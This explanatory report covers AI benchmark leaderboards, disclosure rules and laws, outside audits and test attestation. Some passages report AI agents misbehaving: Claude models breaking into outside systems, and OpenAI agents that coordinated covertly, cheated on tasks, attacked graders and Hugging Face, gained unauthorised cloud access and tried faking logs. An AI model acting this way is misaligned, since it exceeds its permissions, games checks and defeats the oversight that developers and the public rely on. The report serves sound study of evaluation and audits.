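Incident reports show that a failure is possible under real conditions, but finding the incidents can require a very large search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search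 found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

The figure of four in 481 million is little help in estimating how likely a model is to break into a real system, because the search deliberately included many kinds of runs besides cybersecurity tests. A useful rate would be based on the number of runs in which the model had the opportunity to break in. The Institute's figure of nine in 43 is closer to such a rate, but it is for one model with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off.

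## Leaderboards, selective reporting and disclosure rules

Before the public sees a test result, someone has chosen which model, test and run to report. Those choices can raise the published score even if every test was sound.

Many results reach the public through leaderboards, which rank models by score. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard started in 2023 and run by LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. A statistical model named after Bradley and Terry turns the votes into scores:

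P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. This is the Rasch model on another scale, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. A lead of 20 points means that A wins about 53% of the time.

### The best of several equal models

Suppose a company has four variants of a model, all with a true score of 1,200. After some voting, they score 1,193, 1,214, 1,202 and 1,189. The company releases the second variant and withdraws the others, so the public sees 1,214. With new votes, that variant would score 1,200 on average. All four results were within the normal margin of error, and the inflation came only from picking the highest.

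On average, the published score is

true score + c × SE

where SE is the standard error of one variant's score and c is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. With a standard error of 10 points:

| Equal variants tested | c | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |

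Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually finds a better model. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the noise, the winner of 27 would appear about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be real.

### What happened on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants this way. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also sampled live votes from January to March 2025, when unreleased models were appearing under aliases. In that sample they found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard.

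Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To measure how much a second try helps, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Based on the published intervals, the standard error of the first gap is about 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. The 38-point gap is probably due partly to a real difference between the two versions.

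The paper's simulation is less convincing because testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in one passage, while testing 20 adds about 50 in another.

Companies on the leaderboard also collect users' prompts, which they can use for training. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks.

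The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the organizers listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the rankings, because the Bradley–Terry model relies on chains of shared opponents to compare models that were never matched directly.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. LMArena had tested nine for Cohere. It rejects the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because the simulation uses an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena's own analysis found that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. LMArena also argues that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an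 AI judge, so its results are weak evidence of how people vote.

LMArena's objections to the simulation and to ArenaHard are fair. It also argues that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but this doesn't help its case, because chance differences between equal models are what allow selection to inflate scores.

New votes reduce the inflation. If the published score pools old and new votes, the inflation halves when there are as many new votes as old, and falls to a tenth when there are nine times as many. But by then the provider has already used the early score in its launch announcement. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the score had 2,000 new votes. A provider that tests exactly ten avoids the label and still gains 7 or 8 points on average, at the noise level implied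 by LMArena's figure.

LMArena and the paper disagree about how much of the Arena open models make up, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena says the share is 40.9% and that the paper puts it at 8.8%. The paper's text gives 8.9%, but this covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing all the scores would let readers correct for the selection themselves and see how often a company's attempts fail. The programmer Simon Willison considers those failures valuable information that the current rules hide.

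### Llama 4

Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (April 5, 2025), advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick. The post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model that people could download.

Three days later Willison (2025) quoted LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental model to please human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its policy. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the released answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The standard Maverick entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

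Meta had not clearly broken a rule. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the Arena did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had entered the model under a name ending in "Experimental". New votes can correct for selection among equal variants, but they could not have corrected this problem, because they would have given a more precise score for a model that customers couldn't get.

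Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account may be second-hand, since he also said he had almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama.

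Llama 4 also lost points because another organization, Artificial Analysis, had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on its index, and Maverick rose from 49 to 50.

### The case for competing on flawed benchmarks

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have "in some sense, worked". He accepts nearly every criticism of them, including that they encourage gaming, reproduce social biases and favor large companies. But for nearly a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and the winning methods were real improvements even though the test images were public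 and, according to statistical theory, should have been kept hidden.

Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. If method A beats method B on one dataset, it will probably beat B on another, even if both score lower there. Researchers who only need to know which method to build on next can therefore make progress with a test whose scores mean little by themselves.

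Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether model rankings on ImageNet hold on a very different dataset. They built one the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, but the categories don't overlap with ImageNet's, the pictures come from a noisy collection of web images, and no person checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new dataset, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ran from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both.

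They chose designs that marked notable steps over more than a decade, and many of the gaps between those designs were therefore large. The result doesn't show that two designs half a point apart would keep their order. An earlier study they discuss found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets.

### When rankings stop replicating

In the ImageNet experiments, every design learned from the same training images, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. Some developers include more material that resembles the tests, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may explain why one family of models seems better than another. After they trained every model on the same test-like material, most apparent cases of emergent abilities also disappeared, including some that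 the choice of metric could not explain.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They first ranked the models as released. Then, for each benchmark, they trained every model further on the same practice questions and ranked them again. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

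τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, that means two benchmarks ordered a pair of models the same way 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including the two math tests, where it went from 0.55 to 0.84.

This is good evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement between capability tests. But the method measures a model's potential after training, which is useful to a company that plans to train the model on its own data. Someone who will use the model as it comes needs to know how it performs now, as an ordinary leaderboard shows. The models in the experiment also had at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model freely. The method also requires practice questions,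 although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains in agreement without separate training data.

Combining several benchmarks into one ranking also creates a problem that Hardt compares to voting, because adding other models can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose Model A beats Model B on two tests out of three, so its average rank is better, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now ranks above A even though neither model's answers have changed.

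Hardt doesn't expect the old method to keep working by luck. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he believes AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. Stable rankings wouldn't settle many safety questions, because the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to release. A regulator deciding whether a model gives dangerous help with chemistry needs to know how much help it gives.

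### What developers are asked to publish

Readers can correct for some of these problems if they know which model was tested, how often and under what conditions. Four approaches to disclosure cover different parts of this information.

| Approach | What it covers | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's intended uses, test data, metrics, results by group and limitations | The developer, usually following a 2019 template |
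| System card | A model or product, with its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards | The developer, with no standard template |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A company's openness about training data, computing power, testing, use and impact | Outside researchers, who score 100 indicators |
| STREAM | The chemical and biological tests described in a model report | Outside experts, who wrote a checklist that developers may adopt |

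Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when most models performed a single task. Their cards were one or two pages long and broke results down by characteristics such as age and sex, because a good average could hide poor performance for some people.

System cards are longer and less uniform than model cards. In *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, tairc points out that OpenAI has used the term for a larger configuration containing several models, while Anthropic uses it for documents on capabilities, safety tests and release decisions. Two system cards may therefore not be comparable, and a developer can leave out a test without departing from any standard.

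STREAM is narrower than the transparency index but calls for much more detail about what each test measures, how the evaluators ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Some newer efforts cover evaluations in general. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to begin by stating the test's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group with more than 500 members, publishes Evaluation Cards, which collect existing results and mark missing details, such as the prompt or the identity of the evaluator, so that readers don't have to spot the gaps themselves.

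### How much they publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies often published test results but were less open about their methods, reproducibility, the involvement of outsiders and the overlap between training data and test questions.

The 18-point drop overstates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half (Stanford University, 2025). The new entrants can't explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 or Mistral from 55 to 18, but stricter indicators could explain part of those declines. Scoring the 2024 disclosures with the 2025 indicators would separate the effect of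 the new indicators from changes in disclosure.

A high transparency score shows that a company disclosed a lot, regardless of what the disclosures reveal about its models. The score also depends partly on whether the company cooperates. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including IBM, that submitted their own reports. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including xAI and Midjourney.

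Few developers let outsiders check whether training data overlaps with test questions. Zhang, Klyman, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 developers and found that nine provided enough information to do so. Four released their training data, and five published overlap statistics and methods.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed (2025) and two co-authors used the STREAM checklist to assess how the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro cover dangerous capabilities. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed, so the average report is probably worse. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on sample questions and on the details of elicitation, which readers need to interpret a low score.

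All of these measurements predate the first American law on the subject, so they are a baseline for judging whether it changes anything.

### Publication duties in law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for developers. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

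| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that sign; the safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage risk |
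| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, the report on a new model must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

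Companies that sign the safety chapter send their full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish only summaries. This lets officials examine details that are too dangerous to publish, but independent researchers can't check the officials' conclusions from the summaries.

None of the three requires a developer to publish item-level answers, error bars or the number of variants it tested. A company could comply with all of them and give readers too little information to recalculate a single score. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The fines differ greatly in severity. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that meets California's threshold.

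SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That rule would not normally cover an inflated score for chat or coding. General laws against deceptive marketing would apply instead, and officials have already used them against AI companies.

### Penalties for false accuracy claims

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement, saying the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

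A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident of it. They would also need a definition of "severe". Whenever Pieces advertises such a metric, the settlement requires it to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

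The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's 2025 complaint cites independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. A coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. The tool may have worked much better on academic papers, but the company advertised it for all kinds of writing.

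The final order from August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the accuracy of its detection tools without competent and reliable evidence. The company also had to notify customers and must keep the evidence behind its claims. It paid no fine, but each future violation can cost it up to $53,088.

Both cases involved small companies and specific numbers that officials could check against evidence. Meta's score of 1,417 would be harder to challenge this way, because the experimental model did get that score and the launch post said the model was experimental.

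## Outside audits: access, independence and evidence

Anyone with some text to test could check Workado's accuracy claim. Many claims about the safety of a leading AI model are harder to check because they depend on systems and records that only the developer can see. Checking them requires an audit, in which someone other than the team responsible for the systems or claims examines them.

Suppose a developer says that, before release, it tested a model with its safeguards switched off on 300 dangerous tasks, and that the model completed fewer than 25% of them. To check this claim, an auditor needs a criterion, which here is the 25% limit plus a rule for what counts as completing a task. The auditor also needs access to the tasks, the logs and the version of the model without safeguards. The auditor could then gather evidence by rerunning 50 of the tasks and comparing the results with the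 logs. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, perhaps that the results were consistent with the developer's figure, and states which version of the model the opinion covers, what nobody examined and what the auditor took on trust.

An auditor's conclusion can be correct but mislead people who apply it too widely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors might approve a company's main chatbot without examining a riskier internal model, or the company might loosen a filter after the audit. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions.

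### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. For each level, the last column of the table below gives examples of claims that an auditor could not properly check with less access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example of a claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries only | Send inputs and read the outputs | "The model refuses these 500 requests" |
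| Grey-box: some internal information, such as word probabilities or written reasoning | Look for signs that the outputs hide something | "The model showed no sign in its reasoning of underperforming on purpose" |
| White-box: the weights and all internal activity | Calculate attacks, study the model's internal patterns, train it further | "A little extra training won't bring back the dangerous knowledge we removed" |
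| Outside-the-box: training data, code, documents, staff | Trace problems to their source and compare policy with practice | "We didn't train on the test questions" |

An auditor who can only query a model can find failures, but can't rule them out on inputs that nobody tried. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could test many conversations and see no flattery, but it would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model could hardly adapt to something it doesn't represent.

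Access to the weights also makes attacks more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a forbidden answer instead of guessing. Researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on the closed models. Training a model further can reveal capabilities that its safety training suppressed, since a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that safety training. Access to a model does not replace access to its training data, however. Researchers found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets by examining the sets themselves.

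Some auditors think this asks for too much. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor, argues that an audit should establish whether a system treats people badly, and that finding out why is a job for engineers. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find fixable ones. The post describes audits based on all the available records of how a system treated real people, so the auditor doesn't have to invent inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, calling black-box access the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited.

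The blog's method suits a hospital algorithm that has already made thousands of decisions, but it doesn't help much with a model nobody has used yet or a rare disaster that has left no records.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditors may be able to make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this on three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it received and how much of the audited model it could see.

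More access hardly improved estimates of the demographic parity gap between two groups. With a reasonably large probe, it reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.

The results were different for detecting a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50), regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

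The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to internal layers reached an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for a probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. A probe with both the larger training set and internal access reached 0.98. But when the researchers tested such probes on kinds of lies missing from their training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was close to chance.

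A developer that won't reveal a model's internals could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but more queries wouldn't help an auditor who suspects the developer of faking answers. The exact trade-offs between queries and access to internals probably won't carry over to real audits, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five input features, and auditors rarely have thousands of labeled lies to train a probe on.

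### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a three-week check from a long investigation.

| Assurance | Typical time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's statements may be false | $300,000–$600,000 |
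| Moderate | Months; partial view of internals, sampled logs, interviews across the company | The company's tests can be reproduced, and it followed its own release rules | Problems may lie outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| High | Years; full access to models, data and decisions | There were no secret training runs above an agreed size | Someone may have compromised the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
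| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Someone may have found an unknown way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Audits with limited or moderate assurance can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all leading developers, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected moderate assurance to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought high assurance might be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Very high assurance also depends on attestation, meaning signed records of which program ran on which inputs.

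Practice fell well short of these goals. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer and rarely more than a few weeks to test. Some struggled with low query limits or found that the developer had changed the model during the test. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to provide limited assurance. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of leading models. Several members of the Brundage group work for organizations that do these assessments, so they know the field well but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

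### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves pay for most outside assessments. The company usually decides whom to invite, and its contract often limits what the assessors may publish. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside testers without naming them. Even if payment doesn't depend on the findings, assessors who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism.

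Financial auditing shows how outside audits can go wrong. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found audits that followed checklists mechanically and risked missing larger problems. The public also tends to think that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

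Some rules in finance treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay under 15%, an auditor needs at least seven clients, even if they all pay equal fees, and that many are hard to find among the few companies at the frontier of AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay auditors instead. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one.

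When auditors use AI, their independence also depends on the technology they use. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor depends on the same AI model or tools as the system it examines, and whether the audited party could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by a fully independent firm still gets a low grade if it relies on logs the audited party could edit.

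The second question matters because similar models tend to miss the same faults. If the audited system and the auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 20% of problems, 4% of problems get past both when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. Extra auditors of the same kind add little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

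Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure comes from a mathematical model, not from real audits. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. Other assumptions would give a different figure, so it is best read as an illustration of how weaknesses in an audit compound.

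Authentic evidence can still be incomplete. In one set of web records, the recording tool had cut off 74 pages at its size limit of about 8 megabytes. A digital signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but not that it contained the whole page.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate.

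For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, answering seven agreed questions. They could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

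The transcripts let investigators reconstruct what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

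Several important questions were outside the investigation:

- The researchers couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- They did not examine how training had produced the behavior. METR had recently called for investigations of exactly that, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
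- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them.
- They did not cover later events, in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's own report covers the incident from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

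The evidence was incomplete and could have been altered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained control of the computers storing them. METR saw no successful edits but couldn't rule them out. It also found that agents had made small experiments in faking records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts.

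The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan. METR found no clear case of its AI analysts lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

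OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on the report's page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized the narrow scope, and one said that nobody should call the report independent.

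That last criticism is fair about the terms, but the account of what the agents did is based on a large body of raw transcripts, and METR was unusually open about the gaps. The report is good evidence of how the attack unfolded, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has prevented another one.

### Reporting flaws without an invitation

Outside researchers also find flaws that no company asked them to look for. Some of this work can't be arranged with the company in advance. For example, to test whether a company notices someone splitting a harmful project across several accounts, a researcher has to behave like an ordinary user and may have to break the terms of service. The company could then close the researcher's accounts or sue.

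In a 2025 proposal, Shayne Longpre and colleagues recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because an attack on one model often works on others. Software companies already run similar programs, called bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security holes.

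This kind of legal protection is called a safe harbor. If it were too broad, a criminal could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established good practice.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object that deep access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. The risk is real, since even ordinary queries can help a competitor copy a model's abilities. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take anything away, because they could run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Inspectors can handle sensitive material, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 of them to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that developers already accept a comparable risk from employees, whom competitors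 regularly try to hire.

Remote access still needs work. Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's questions, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about source code, which reveals little about what a trained model will do, but the weights and training records can reveal more.

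Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, because a $1 million audit would take a tiny share of their revenue, although staff time would add to the cost. A more serious problem is that a careful company that pays for a voluntary audit takes on a cost that careless competitors avoid.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois will remove that advantage for companies covered by its SB 315. The law, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits. In Europe, companies that sign the EU code of practice must arrange independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

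How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on what auditors can see, who chooses them and how often they audit. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major releases and incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days. OpenAI's agents, for example, set up their main message board on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

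## Technical proof that a test was run as stated

An auditor who visits a developer's offices still has to trust that the model being tested is the one customers will get. The developer also wants to keep the auditor from taking the weights, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so the developer can't train on them beforehand. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce how much they have to trust each other.

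### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns any file, from a one-line note to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A commitment is a published value that ties its publisher to the exact contents of a file without revealing them. Suppose an auditor publishes the hash of 500 secret questions in March and releases the questions in September. Anyone can then hash the released file, and if the result matches the March hash, the auditor didn't swap in easier questions. A hash hides long files well, but the contents of a short file can be guessed. If a developer commits to a predicted score by hashing "67%", an outsider can hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and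 see which one matches. Adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

With these tools, a developer could sign a statement that a model scored 67% on a test, identifying each by its hash. The signature would prove who made the claim, but not that anyone ran the test.

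### Running the test in protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, rely on a chip to certify the run. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs there. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign attestations. An audit then has five steps:

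1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a record containing the public key and a hash of the software.
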